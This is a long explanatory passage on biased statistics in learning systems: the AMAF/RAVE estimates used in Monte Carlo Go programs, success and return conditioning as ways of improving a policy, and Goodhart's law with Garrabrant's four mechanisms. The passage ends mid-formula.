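AMAF gets more data from each simulation. According to *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), each side's moves in a playout tend to cover about half the board. On a 9×9 board, one simulation therefore provides a result for around 40 moves, while the direct average gets a result for only one. After 3,000 simulations, a typical move would have about 1,500 results, and the standard error of its win rate would be 1.3 percentage points.

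Gelly and Silver illustrate the two estimates with six simulations from one position. Move a lost both games in which it came first, but the player won three of the five games that contained it. Move b won two of the three games in which it came first, but only two of the five that contained it. These totals are enough to work out what happened in each game:

| Games | First move | Later in the game | Result |
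|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | a | b | lost |
| 2 | b | a | won |
| 1 | b | neither | lost |
| 1 | another move | a | won |

Move b has the higher direct average, 2/3 against 0/2, but a has the higher AMAF average, 3/5 against 2/5. In the four games with both moves, the player won when b came first and lost when a came first. AMAF ignores the order, so both moves get the same two wins and two losses from those games. Six games are too few to show which move is better, but if order matters this much, AMAF will keep rating the wrong move higher however many games the program simulates.

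### Where the bias comes from

AMAF assumes that a move is worth about the same no matter when a player makes it. This is often roughly true in Go, because stones stay where they are and distant parts of the board can be nearly independent. But in a local fight, one nearby stone can make a move pointless or urgent. Distant stones sometimes matter too. A ladder is a chase that runs diagonally across the board, and a single stone in the opposite corner can decide who wins it.

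The bias can also include ordinary confounding, because many programs do not choose their playout moves purely at random. In Gelly and Silver's program, MoGo, the playouts tried to save stones that the opponent's last move had threatened to capture. Rescue moves would then occur mostly in games where stones were in danger, and they could look bad for the same reason that aspirin looked harmful in the doctors' records. In *AMAF/RAVE + heavy playouts*, a message to a Go programmers' mailing list, Tobi asked whether AMAF was still safe with playouts like these, since the argument for ignoring move order seemed to require random playouts.

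### How the weight shifts

Gelly and Silver did not try to remove the bias. They took a weighted average of the two estimates and reduced the weight of AMAF as the search went on:

Q⋆(s, a) = (1 − β) Q(s, a) + β Q̃(s, a), with β = √(k / (3n + k))

Here n is the number of simulations that have visited the position, and k is the number of visits at which the two estimates have equal weight. If k is 1,000, AMAF's weight is 100% at the start, 88% after 100 visits, 50% after 1,000 and 18% after 10,000.

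In the six-game example, this formula gives move a about 59% and move b about 40%, so the program would investigate a first. If the four averages stayed the same as the search continued, b would overtake a after 230 visits.

The formula for β was a practical choice, and the 2011 article derives another from the error of the combined estimate. The direct average has only random error, which shrinks with the number of games. AMAF has less random error at first, but its bias never shrinks. The weight that minimises the mean squared error in a roughly even position is

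β = ñ / (n + ñ + 4nñb²)

where n is now the number of simulations that started with the move, ñ the number that contained it at any point, and b the bias. The derivation treats the two estimates as independent, although they share simulations, which Gelly and Silver acknowledge. On a 9×9 board the new formula added 80 points to MoGo's Elo rating, a scale on which a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games.

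The formula also shows how much weight a biased statistic deserves. If AMAF is off by 10 percentage points, then even with unlimited data it deserves no more weight than a direct average over 25 games, whose typical random error is also 10 points. In the earlier item example, the raw win rate of 68.9% was 21.4 points above the causal value of 47.5%. By the same calculation, an unlimited number of recorded games would be about as informative as five or six games with the item assigned at random.

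### The test against GnuGo

Gelly and Silver tested RAVE in MoGo on a 9×9 board against GnuGo 3.7.10, a strong conventional program. MoGo ran 3,000 simulations per move and played 2,300 games for each setting of k. It won 24% of its games without RAVE and between 50% and 60% with it. RAVE did not noticeably slow the simulations, so the comparison is also fair on computing time. The playouts in both versions used MoGo's rules for saving stones and matching patterns, so AMAF was useful, at least in this program, even though the playouts were not purely random.

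The best results came with k at 1,000 or more. With k at 1,000, AMAF still has a weight of 32% after 3,000 visits, and it has more weight in positions deeper in the tree, which the program visits less often. The test therefore shows that a biased estimate can help while it still has considerable influence, but it provides less evidence about what happens after the bias has faded.

Gelly and Silver write that the RAVE algorithm "learns very quickly, but it is often wrong." A good move with a poor AMAF value may go untried for many simulations. They prove that the search still converges to perfect play if β falls to zero and the program keeps a bonus for rarely tried moves. But their program played best without this bonus, so the proof does not cover the version they preferred. They defend that version by arguing that the rapid estimates help more than they hurt on average.

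Later tests support this, with some exceptions. *Generalized Rapid Action Value Estimation* (Cazenave, 2015) reports that a tuned RAVE program won 89.6% of 9×9 games against plain UCT when both had 1,000 playouts per move, but only 73.2% when both had 10,000. This is consistent with AMAF helping mainly by making up for a shortage of direct results. The paper also mentions that CadiaPlayer, a program that plays many different games, became much stronger at checkers and Othello with RAVE but slightly weaker at Skirmish.

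Reducing the weight of AMAF too quickly can also make a program play worse. With 10,000 playouts, the setting that reduced it fastest in Cazenave's test won only 29.0% of its games against UCT. A likely reason is that his RAVE program had no bonus for rarely tried moves. AMAF partly replaces this bonus because it keeps updating the value of moves that the program is not choosing. If its weight falls too soon, a move that lost its first few playouts may never be tried again.

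### Why a wrong estimate did little damage

MoGo could simulate the outcome of actually playing a move at any time. If AMAF rated a bad move highly, the program tried it, lost simulated games, and lowered the move's value. Correcting the mistake took a fraction of a second of computing time and didn't require anyone to lose a real game or take the wrong medicine.

The simulator also made it possible to measure the bias. Gelly and Silver suggest predicting it by comparing a move's AMAF value with its direct average after many simulations, or trying several values for the bias and keeping the one that wins the most games. An analyst with only a record of other people's choices can do neither, and so cannot know how quickly to reduce the weight of a biased win rate. Without new trials, the analyst also has no direct average to shift the weight to.

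Even the direct average is unbiased only for the simulated players, whose moves may be poor. Gelly and Silver built a playout policy that beat MoGo's hand-written one in over 90% of head-to-head games. But when they used policies of this kind inside the search, the program won 9% of its games against an easy setting of GnuGo, compared with 49% with the hand-written policy. They suggest that each policy is biased towards certain kinds of games, so its average results can be a poor prediction even when its individual moves are good.

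### What replaced RAVE

These results no longer describe the strongest Go programs. AlphaGo, which beat the professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, used neural networks to guide its search. *Spatial Average Pooling for Computer Go* explains that a policy network influences which moves the program tries, and a value network evaluates positions. The policy network replaced RAVE in suggesting moves before the search has any results. Like RAVE's, its influence on a move declines as the program tries that move more often.

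AMAF is still useful where there is no time to train a network. In general game playing, for example, a program learns the rules of an unfamiliar game shortly before it has to play. Cazenave's 2015 GRAVE algorithm is designed for such cases. If a position has had few visits, often fewer than 50 or 100, GRAVE uses the AMAF statistics of an earlier position on the same path. These come from more games but fit the current position less closely. Gelly and Silver had seen no benefit from this, but GRAVE won 66.0% of its 9×9 games against RAVE with 1,000 playouts per move and 54.4% with 10,000. *Generalized Rapid Action Value Estimation in Memory-Constrained Environments* (2026) adapts GRAVE to computers that must delete parts of the tree to save memory. For positions missing from the tree, the program relies entirely on AMAF.

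In *Monte Carlo Permutation Search*, Cazenave (2025) adds a third statistic, the average result of all playouts that contain both the candidate move and the moves leading to the current position, in any order. The order of the moves does not affect the final board in Hex, a board game without captures, but it can change the winner in AtariGo, where the first capture wins. Cazenave therefore counts a capturing move and an ordinary move to the same point as different moves, which restores some of the missing context to the statistic.

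With two seconds per move, the new algorithm won 76% of its games against GRAVE in Hex on an 11×11 board and 64% in Go on a 13×13 board, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points. On the smallest Hex board it won slightly less than half. It weights each of the three averages by the number of games used to calculate it, without allowing for bias. Every game that starts with a move also contains it, so the direct average never gets more than half of the weight. For a move that the program rarely tries first, the biased averages can have most of the weight throughout the search, so the algorithm's success does not depend on the gradual fading of their influence that Gelly and Silver used to justify RAVE.

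## The case for imitating what winners did, and the objection from luck

A system can also learn from past runs without scoring individual actions. Developers collect runs, discard the failures and train a policy to imitate the actions in the successes. This method is called success conditioning, and in each situation the resulting policy chooses actions with probability P(action | win). In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) proves that under certain conditions this method never lowers the success rate, even though P(action | win) partly reflects how often each action was taken in the past runs.

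Developers of language models use the method widely. In rejection sampling, a model writes many answers, and developers fine-tune it on those that score highly. Russo calls this a core part of post-training and cites Meta's Llama models. STaR trains a model on its own written reasoning whenever that reasoning led to a correct answer, and DeepSeek used the same strategy to stabilise the reinforcement learning of its R1 model. In robotics, an automatic success detector can select which of its own attempts a robot learns from.

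### How imitation changes a policy

Let π₀(a | s) be the probability that the behaviour policy takes action a in state s. Q(s, a) is the chance of success after that action, and V(s) is the chance of success from that state averaged over all actions. Bayes' rule then gives the policy that imitates the successes:

π₊(a | s) = π₀(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s)

Suppose half of the runs from some state succeed. An action that succeeds 60% of the time there becomes 1.2 times as common, and one that succeeds 40% of the time becomes 0.8 times as common. An action that succeeds half the time keeps its share, however popular it is. Popularity does no harm here because the new policy only adjusts the old one.

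The adjustment can be very small. An action that always succeeds in this state can at most double its share, for example from 1% to 2%, and an action that nobody tried stays at zero.

Russo illustrates this with a choice between two slot machines. The first pays out with probability 0.495 and the second with 0.505. The behaviour policy plays each half of the time, so it succeeds in 50% of runs. Among the successful runs, 49.5% used the first machine and 50.5% the second. A policy that imitates these proportions succeeds with probability 0.495² + 0.505² = 0.50005. Always playing the second machine would give 0.505, so imitation achieves 1% of the possible gain. If the developers repeated the procedure with fresh runs each time, they would need about 230 rounds before the policy chose the second machine 99% of the time.

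### Why exact imitation cannot make the policy worse

Russo's main result is that three quantities are equal in every state:

- the relative improvement, which is the gain in the chance of success from using the new policy for one step and the old one afterwards, divided by V(s);
- the size of the policy change, measured by the chi-squared divergence, Σ_a π₀(a | s) × (π₊(a | s) / π₀(a | s) − 1)²;
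- the action-influence, which is the variance of Q(s, a) over the actions of the old policy, divided by V(s)².

In the slot machine example, all three are 0.0001. The success rate rises by 0.00005, which is 0.0001 of 0.5.

The equality follows from the reweighting formula, which makes the relative change in an action's probability, π₊/π₀ − 1, equal to the action's relative advantage over the average, (Q − V)/V. The average square of the relative change is the chi-squared divergence, and the average square of the relative advantage is the action-influence. The relative improvement is the average product of the two, which is the same average square because they are equal.

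An average of squares cannot be negative, so using the new policy for one step never lowers the chance of success. The same argument applies to every later step, so the new policy is at least as good as the old one from every state. Russo states in a corollary that the overall success rate strictly increases, but he proves only that it doesn't fall. If all the actions in each state are equally good, imitation doesn't change the policy.

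The result also connects imitation to trust-region methods, which limit how far a policy can move in one update because estimates from the old policy's runs become unreliable once the new policy visits different states. The trust region is the range of permitted changes. Russo proves that success conditioning maximises a first-order estimate of the improvement within such a region. In this region, the average chi-squared change in the policy over the states of successful runs is at most the average action-influence over the same states. The data determine this limit, whereas developers usually choose it in other trust-region methods.

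Chi-squared limits are especially strict about rare actions. If the old policy takes an action with a small probability δ, a fixed chi-squared limit lets that probability rise only to √δ, up to a constant factor. A limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a more common measure of change, allows roughly 1/log(1/δ). For an action taken once in 10,000 times, these expressions are 0.01 and 0.11.

Because the three quantities are equal, developers can estimate the improvement without running the new policy, by comparing the probabilities that the old and new models give to each action in the successful runs. If the two models barely differ, imitation has achieved little. Russo therefore says the method fails visibly, by hardly changing the policy.

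The proof covers exact imitation, but a trained model only approximates it. For text generation, Russo shows that the approximation changes the success rate by at most √(Δ/2), where Δ is the model's excess prediction loss on the successful texts. An excess loss of 0.02 could therefore lower the success rate by as much as 10 percentage points, far more than imitation raises it in the slot machine example.

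### The objection from luck

Many of the criticisms concern a related method, return conditioning. Success conditioning uses only whether a run won or lost, while return conditioning uses the run's total reward, or return, which can take many values. Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, noticed that even a poor run is a perfect example of how to get a poor return. They trained a policy to predict each action from the state and the return that followed, then gave it a high return as the target. They reported that this method still performed significantly worse than the best reinforcement learning algorithms.

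Decision Transformer popularized the idea in 2021, using the type of neural network that underlies most language models. *RvS* (2021) placed many such methods in a common framework, in which the policy is given a target, either a particular goal or an average future reward.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, objected that a run's high return can be due to luck. In their gambling example, the data contain three actions in equal proportions. One action always pays 1, and the other two are gambles that lose money on average. Of the runs that paid 1, two thirds took the safe action and one third took a gamble with an average return of −2.5. A policy that imitates these runs earns 1 × 2/3 − 2.5 × 1/3 ≈ −0.17 on average, whereas always taking the safe action earns 1.

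The proportions imply that half of the gambles return 1, so the other half must lose 6 on average. These losses don't affect the imitator's choice because it copies only what people did when they got 1. More data would not help, since the proportions would stay the same. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* describes a similar problem in simulated communities of scientists, where copying successful work does harm because success is a noisy signal.

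Conditioning a policy on a high target return can make it perform worse than the behavior it learned from. In *Dichotomy of Control*, Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) compare an action that always returns 10 with one that returns 100 with a probability of 1% and otherwise returns 0. If both actions appear equally often in the data, the average return is 5.5. A policy conditioned on the highest recorded return, 100, always chooses the second action and earns 1 on average.

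Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out when a request for a high return succeeds. The environment must be nearly deterministic, the record must contain enough runs with the requested return, and the developers must know which return to request. Under a further consistency condition on the target, the average return falls short of the request by at most

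ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

where ε is the largest chance that a step departs from its usual result, α is the share of runs with the requested return, and H is the number of steps. With 10 steps, a 0.1% chance of a surprise at each step and one run in ten at the target, the limit is 1.2, on a scale where 10 is the highest possible return.

Even when luck plays no part, the second condition can be hard to meet. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic task in which the behaviour policy rarely takes many good actions in a row. If the task has H steps, a return-conditioned policy would need on the order of 10^(H/2) runs to learn the right first action, which is ten billion runs for 20 steps. Algorithms that estimate the value of each state can avoid this problem by combining good parts of different runs.

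In the paper's benchmark tests, such algorithms did better on most data sets, especially in mazes where the recorded behaviour was very erratic. But Decision Transformer outperformed them on a robotic-hand task with only 25 human demonstrations. Brandfonbrener and colleagues conclude that imitation is an excellent practical choice when its requirements hold, but not a general solution.

### Repairs that average out the luck

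Paster and colleagues proposed conditioning on the average return of similar runs. Their method, ESPER, works in three phases:

1. A neural network sorts the runs into clusters. Its training penalises clusters that help a second network predict random events in the environment, so that the clusters reflect what the agent did and not what happened to it.
2. The program calculates the average return of each cluster.
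3. It trains a policy to predict actions from the state and this average, and then asks for a high average.

In the gambling example, each cluster could contain all the runs with one action. The safe action would then average 1 and the gamble −2.5, so a request for 1 would always lead to the safe action.

Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with Decision Transformer and with CQL, an algorithm that estimates the value of actions. They tested all three on the gambling example, on Connect Four against an opponent with a random weakness, and on a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048. The highest possible average return was 1 in each task, and the scores are averages over three training runs:

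| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four result for Decision Transformer is uncertain because, according to the paper's text, Decision Transformer could not get more than 0.2. In 2048, increasing the data from 5% to 100% of 5 million frames did not improve Decision Transformer, but it brought ESPER's returns closer to the requested ones. But ESPER needs a reasonably good model of the environment, and its results can vary with the clusters it happens to find.

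Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues use a more general summary of each run's future. They train it to contain information about the agent's later actions, but no information about later rewards or states beyond what can be predicted from the history and the current action. A separate model estimates the average return for each possible summary, and the policy acts on the summary with the highest estimate.

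Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues tested their method on two slot machines that the behaviour policy played badly. In one version, the better machine pays out 90% of the time but gets only 10% of the plays, while the other pays out 10% of the time and gets 90% of the plays. Each machine produces half of the payouts, so success conditioning picks each one half the time. With 1,000 recorded plays, their method came close to the best possible result in this version and in several milder ones.

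### Russo's reply

Russo argues that the failures attributed to luck come from defining success in a way that doesn't match the true objective. Someone who wants a high average return should not define success as "the return was 100". Russo proposes rescaling returns to lie between 0 and 1 and labelling each run a success with probability equal to its rescaled return. The chance of success then rises and falls with the average return, so the guarantee applies.

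A choice between a sure 10 and a 1% chance of 100 shows this. Dividing each return by 100 to get the probability of a success label gives the sure action a 10% chance of the label and the gamble a 1% chance. Starting from an even split, a policy that imitates the successes chooses the sure action 10/11 of the time. The average return rises from 5.5 to 9.2, whereas the policy conditioned on a return of 100 earned 1. The luck in the environment is the same in both cases, and only the definition of success differs.

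Russo also derives how much a proxy criterion helps or hurts in a given state:

gain with the proxy / gain with the faithful criterion = √(Ĩ / I) × correlation

Both gains refer to the true objective. Ĩ is the action-influence under the proxy, and I is the same quantity under the faithful criterion. The correlation is between the actions' advantages under the two criteria. For the sure 10 and the gamble, Ĩ is 1 and I is 0.67, while the correlation is −1 because the proxy ranks the two actions in the wrong order. The formula gives −1.22, which matches the ratio of the actual changes, −4.5 to +3.68.

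A proxy can also do better than the faithful criterion. Russo imagines 100 slot machines with payouts between 0 and 1, which the behaviour policy plays equally often. Ninety-nine pay 0.5 on average, mostly in amounts close to 0 or 1. The other pays 0.9 on average, and its payouts rarely differ much from that. Faithful imitation raises the better machine's share of plays only from 1% to 1.8%, because its average payout is less than twice that of the others.

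Now suppose success means a payout above 0.8. The special machine succeeds about 92% of the time, compared with about 30% for a typical ordinary machine, and its share rises to around 3%. If the threshold is 0.99, the special machine succeeds only 1.5% of the time and a typical ordinary machine about 6%, so imitation moves away from the best machine. A moderately high threshold helps by separating the machines more sharply, but an extreme one favors machines with more variable payouts.

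Russo's reply does not explain every case. In the test with the neglected better machine, the return is a win or a loss, so the criterion matches the objective exactly. Imitation raises the success rate from 18% to 50%, as the theorem allows, but the best policy would reach 90%. The action-influence is large, at 1.78, so a small influence cannot explain the shortfall. Paster and colleagues' version of 2048 also has a win-or-nothing reward, and Decision Transformer still did much worse than ESPER. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from Russo comparing the imitator with the record it learned from, while the critics compare it with the best possible policy.

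### Many goals at once

Imitating successes can make a policy worse even when the success criterion is correct. In *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) studied agents that pursue several goals. Developers often relabel such an agent's runs, counting each one as a success for whichever goal it reached, even if the agent was aiming for another.

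Suppose a robot can turn left or right. A left turn leads to the kitchen 60% of the time and to the garage 40% of the time, and a right turn does the reverse. The robot turns left when its goal is the kitchen and right when its goal is the garage, and both goals are equally common. It succeeds 60% of the time, which is the best it can do. Of the runs that ended in the kitchen, 60% began with a left turn and 40% with a right turn. A robot that turns left and right in those proportions to get to the kitchen will reach it only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

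The robot gets worse because relabelling mixes the runs for both goals. Imitation improves on the average of the two policies, which reaches the kitchen 50% of the time, but the robot already had a better policy for that goal. The loss also depends on chance. If a left turn always led to the kitchen, every run that ended there would have begun with a left turn, and imitation would do no harm. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that repeating the procedure can make a policy worse each time. With a single goal, relabelling doesn't mix runs for different goals, and they find, as Russo does, that imitation improves the policy.

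Their fix divides the imitated policy by the average policy to isolate how much each action contributes to the goal, then applies this ratio to the policy that was already pursuing the goal. On a standard set of goal-reaching tasks, the median improvement over ordinary imitation was only 3%. It was 149% when the researchers skewed the mix of actions and 62% when they skewed the mix of goals. They suggest that the standard tasks may be accidentally easy because the data are nearly balanced.

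### When the record leaves out what the winners knew

Russo's theorem assumes that the behaviour policy chooses each action based only on the recorded state, apart from random variation. The item example shows what happens with and without this condition. The following calculation applies Russo's formula to the example's invented figures and does not appear in his paper.

If the record includes the mid-game state, the condition holds. Players who are ahead buy the item 80% of the time. They win 75% of the games in which they buy it and 76% of all games in which they are ahead, so the imitator buys it in 80% × 75/76 = 78.9% of these games. For players who are behind, purchases fall from 10% to 8.2%. Both changes help because the item is harmful, and the overall win rate rises from 50.25% to 50.32%. This is only about 3% of the improvement that never buying the item would bring.

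If the record leaves out the state, the imitator sees only that 45% of all players and 61.7% of winners bought the item. It buys the item 61.7% of the time, whether it is ahead or behind, and its win rate falls to 49.4%:

| | Purchases in the record | Purchases by the imitator | Win rate in the record | Imitator's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State recorded, ahead | 80% | 78.9% | 76.00% | 76.05% |
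| State recorded, behind | 10% | 8.2% | 24.50% | 24.59% |
| State missing | 45% | 61.7% | 50.25% | 49.4% |

The imitator wins fewer games only because it buys the item more often, not because it can't see the state. The item lowers the chance of winning by 5 percentage points in either state, so a player who bought it at random 45% of the time would still win 50.25% of games.

The assumption fails because the record omits the mid-game state, which influenced the purchases. In Russo's proof, Q(s, a) is both the success rate of an action in the record and the chance of success when the new policy takes that action. With the state missing, the two differ. Buyers in the record won 68.9% of their games, but an imitator that buys the item wins 47.5% of the time.

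This failure is hidden. The policy changes by 0.113 on the chi-squared measure, compared with less than 0.004 in either state when the record is complete. According to Russo's equality, a change this large should raise the win rate by 11%, to 55.9%. A developer who relied on the equality would be more confident in the harmful update than in the helpful one.

Russo notes that the state may have to include the full history of a run, for example if several different policies produced the data. This helps if the missing information can be inferred from the history, as a list of earlier captures might show who is ahead, but not if the players relied on something that left no trace in the record. *From Individual to Social Imitation* (2026) describes a similar problem among organisations, where a practice shared by successful ones can have different consequences for an organisation that adopts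 it but differs in its other choices.

Luck and confounding both produce successes that an imitator cannot repeat, but averaging over more cases corrects only for luck. Luck is chance that had no influence on the choice, usually because it came after the action, whereas a confounder influenced the choice beforehand. Suppose people can choose whether to bet that a coin will show heads. If they choose without knowing the result, the average over many bets is close to the correct win rate of 50%. If they secretly see the coin first and bet only when it shows heads, every recorded bet wins. Averaging over more of these bets still gives 100%, although someone who can't see the coin would win only half of the time.

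Correcting for luck can therefore make confounding worse. Suppose a developer used ESPER on the item record without the mid-game state and obtained one cluster for buyers and one for non-buyers. A policy conditioned on the cluster with the higher average win rate would always buy the item and win 47.5% of its games, even fewer than the simple imitator. Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes that rewards and transitions, given the recorded history and action, are the same in the data as in the environment. A hidden confounder breaks this assumption.

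Whether the condition holds depends largely on who produced the runs. A language model that generates its own training answers chooses each word based on the text so far, and the record contains all of that text. When a model imitates successful work by people, its training data may omit things they knew, such as an experimental result that led them to choose their approach.

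## The case from Goodhart's law: acting on a proxy breaks its link to the goal

A win rate that is accurate for recorded games can become inaccurate once a system acts on it. In the item example, players with the item won 68.9% of their games. If half of all players followed a system's advice to always buy it, and the rest kept their old habits, its win rate would fall to 54.1%. If everyone always bought it, the rate would fall to 47.5%. Under the old habits, a player who bought the item was probably ahead. That becomes less likely as more players buy it because of its win rate.

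This is an example of Goodhart's law. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart noticed that regularities in British monetary data tended to break down when policymakers relied on them. He wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). The popular version is that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) attributes this version to Marilyn Strathern, but *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the wording and Strathern with popularizing it.

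The economist Robert Lucas made a related argument in 1976, known as the Lucas critique. Governments used models based on how people had behaved under earlier policies, but people change their behaviour when they expect a new policy, so the old relationships may not hold. For example, if surprise inflation once reduced unemployment, a government that keeps inflation permanently high may get no lasting benefit, because firms and workers come to expect it. The item's win rate would fall even without such adaptation, because the reasons for buying it have changed, even though its effect on the game has not.

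### Four mechanisms

Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, argued that Goodhart's law covers at least four different mechanisms, which he and David Manheim later defined more formally. Below, G is the goal and M is the measure used as its proxy.

Regressional failures come from noise. If M = G + noise, cases with a very high M tend to have both a high G and high noise. Suppose G and the noise are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and equal variance. A case with M = 4 then has an expected G of only 2, but it is still a better choice than a case with M = 3, whose expected G is 1.5. Garrabrant therefore considers this mechanism the most benign of the four, although it is the hardest to avoid, since it appears whenever the proxy is not exactly the goal.

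In extremal failures, optimisation pushes M out of the range in which people observed its relationship with G. The learned relationship may have been too simple, like a straight line that fits a short stretch of a curve. The relationship itself may also change at some point a:

G = M + x if M ≤ a, and G = M + y if M > a

Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind speed, whose relationship to height changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, so even a correct model of that layer would fail higher up. Garrabrant also imagines two correlated quantities, a proxy and a goal, whose possible values all lie inside a circle centred on zero. The point with the highest proxy value among a few random points will usually do well on the goal too, but among an enormous number of points it will lie at the far edge of the circle, where the goal is close to zero.

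Causal failures require an intervention. Suppose a third quantity X influences both the measure and the goal:

M = X + noise, and G = X + other noise

A high value of the proxy M predicts a high value of the goal G because their common cause, X, is probably high. Suppose the three sources of variation are independent and normal, with mean zero and equal variance. If M happens to be 4, the expected G is 2. But if someone sets M to 4, X doesn't change, so the expected G is still 0.

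Adversarial failures involve another agent with a different goal. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, a regulator selects states with a high G_R + X, where G_R is the regulator's goal and X is an error with a mean of zero. An agent who knows this acts first and selects states with a high G_A × X, where G_A is the agent's own goal. In these states, G_A and X mostly have the same sign. The regulator's selection then leaves mostly states where X is positive, and G_A is positive in these too, as the agent wanted.

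The regulator can also create the problem by offering a reward. In a possibly untrue story about colonial India, British officials paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money.

### Three kinds of causal failure

Manheim and Garrabrant divide causal failures according to where someone intervenes. For example, a patient's infection causes a fever, which raises a thermometer's reading. The goal is to cure the infection, and the proxy is a normal reading. If someone cools the thermometer, the reading falls and nothing else changes. This is metric manipulation, and the paper's own example is a teacher who alters students' grades. If a doctor gives a drug that lowers the fever but doesn't treat the infection, the reading also becomes useless as a sign of recovery. This is an intermediary intervention, because the doctor changes a step between the goal and the measure.

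The third kind is a shared cause intervention. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher whose students take two tests with correlated scores. If the teacher trains general test-taking skills, this changes a major cause of the correlation, and one score may become a poorer guide to the other, though the students can still be better off.

The item example shows that a proxy can break down while the goal improves. Suppose a training programme put every player ahead by mid-game without changing their buying habits. They would win 76% of their games, up from 50.25%. Players with the item would win 75% and players without it 80%, so the old association between the item and winning would be reversed.

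Always buying the item is metric manipulation because it changes the purchase without changing the mid-game state. The example differs from the pure case only in that the item itself is slightly harmful.

A causal failure can happen without a mistake about causes. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a regulator who chooses sites for windmills using an accurate model of wind speed. If the regulator builds enough windmills in one place, they slow the wind, and the model no longer applies.

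### Selecting and forcing

Garrabrant proposed a test that distinguishes causal failures from the other three types. A causal failure disappears if one only selects cases in which the proxy is already high, and it appears when one forces the proxy up. For the item, the results are these:

| What is done | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Select the games in which players bought the item | 68.9% |
| Change nothing | 50.25% |
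| Force every player to buy the item | 47.5% |

Someone who bets on games could profit from the item's win rate. If she always backs players who have bought it, she will win 68.9% of her bets, and she doesn't need to know why they bought it. But if a coach orders players to buy the item because of its win rate, they will lose more often.

Many choices in machine learning resemble the bettor's. Garrabrant gives the example of a developer who tests several finished algorithms on sample inputs and keeps the best. Choosing an algorithm doesn't change how well it works, so no causal failure can occur. Manheim and Garrabrant add that someone who only selects among options can still make regressional or extremal errors, and that overlooking a shared cause can make these errors worse.

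### Errors that exist before optimisation

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse in the link between proxy and goal that optimisation causes, but confounding exists before anyone optimises. The item's win rate is 21.4 points above its causal value whether or not anyone uses it, and acting on that win rate loses games.

Confounding also differs from regressional error in that more data does not reduce it. Suppose a system compares ten items identical to the one in the example, with 100 recorded games for each. Their win rates will differ by chance, and the highest will typically be about 76%, which is 28.5 points above the causal value of 47.5%. About 7 of these points are regressional error, from picking the luckiest item, and 21.4 are confounding. With 10,000 games per item, the highest win rate would typically be about 69.6%. The regressional error would fall to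 0.7 points, but the confounding would still be 21.4.

Some regressional error remains no matter how much data there is. If a basketball scout uses height as a proxy for skill, measuring more players won't make height a perfect predictor of skill. But in the simple model with normal noise, the option that scores highest on the proxy is still the best choice on average. Confounding can reverse the ranking, as it does for the item.

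The other two mechanisms can also make the learned win rate misleading. Suppose players in the record never bought more than one copy of the item. A system that buys five copies in every game is relying on a relationship that nobody has observed at that level, and a million more ordinary games would contain no examples of it. Now suppose the game's publisher profits from selling the item and knows that the system recommends items by win rate. The publisher could give free copies to players who are far ahead. This would increase the item's win rate, the system's recommendations and the publisher's sales, but the item would be just as harmful.

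These problems need different remedies. Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* sorts Goodhart problems by whether a person or system is wrong about which variables influence which (structure), the form of that influence (function), or the random variation (randomness). Treating the raw win rate as the item's effect is an error about structure, since it ignores the mid-game state's influence on the purchase. Assuming that five copies work like one is an error about function, and trusting the luckiest of ten items is an error about randomness. A larger sample directly addresses only the error about randomness.

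Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi show in *On the strength of goodhart's law* that a model that learns without accounting for causal structure can end up with a proxy that diverges from the true goal. They distinguish three structures: an ordinary confounder, a new structure they call "mirror confounding", and a cascading structure adapted from earlier work. Each includes a true goal, a proxy and the variables the model learns from, and some also include hidden variables. They presented the work as a poster at ICML's *2nd Workshop on Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment (MoFA)* in July 2025. How often such divergence occurs in real systems is a separate, empirical question.

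### When selection alone does harm

Garrabrant's view that regressional error is benign depends on how often very large errors occur. Extreme values are so rare in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution, that they can almost be ignored, but they are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of incomes or earthquake sizes.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic* considers a proxy that is the sum of the true goal and an independent error. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the goal's, cases with extremely high proxy values mostly have enormous errors, so selecting them hardly improves the goal. If the error's tail is light enough, selecting for high proxy values still improves the goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law from a strong one. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously*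 (2025), in the weak form the correlation between proxy and goal fades until further optimisation is useless, while in the strong form further optimisation lowers the goal.

One objection to these results is that proxy errors are rarely independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi therefore allow the two to be related. If both follow normal distributions and the goal varies more than the error, then for a high threshold m

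E[G | M > m] ≈ m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, which is positive if they tend to be high together. If a is 4, b is 1 and c is 0, the average goal among the selected cases is about 0.8m. It is about 0.71m if c is 1, and m if c is −1. In all three cases a higher threshold gives a higher average goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign Goodhart, because the goal continues to rise although its correlation with the proxy among the selected cases falls to zero.

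They also construct a case of the strong form. The goal is never negative and averages 1, and the error has a heavy tail and tends to be largest when the goal is lowest. For a high threshold,

E[G | M > m] ≈ (η / m)^(k − 1)

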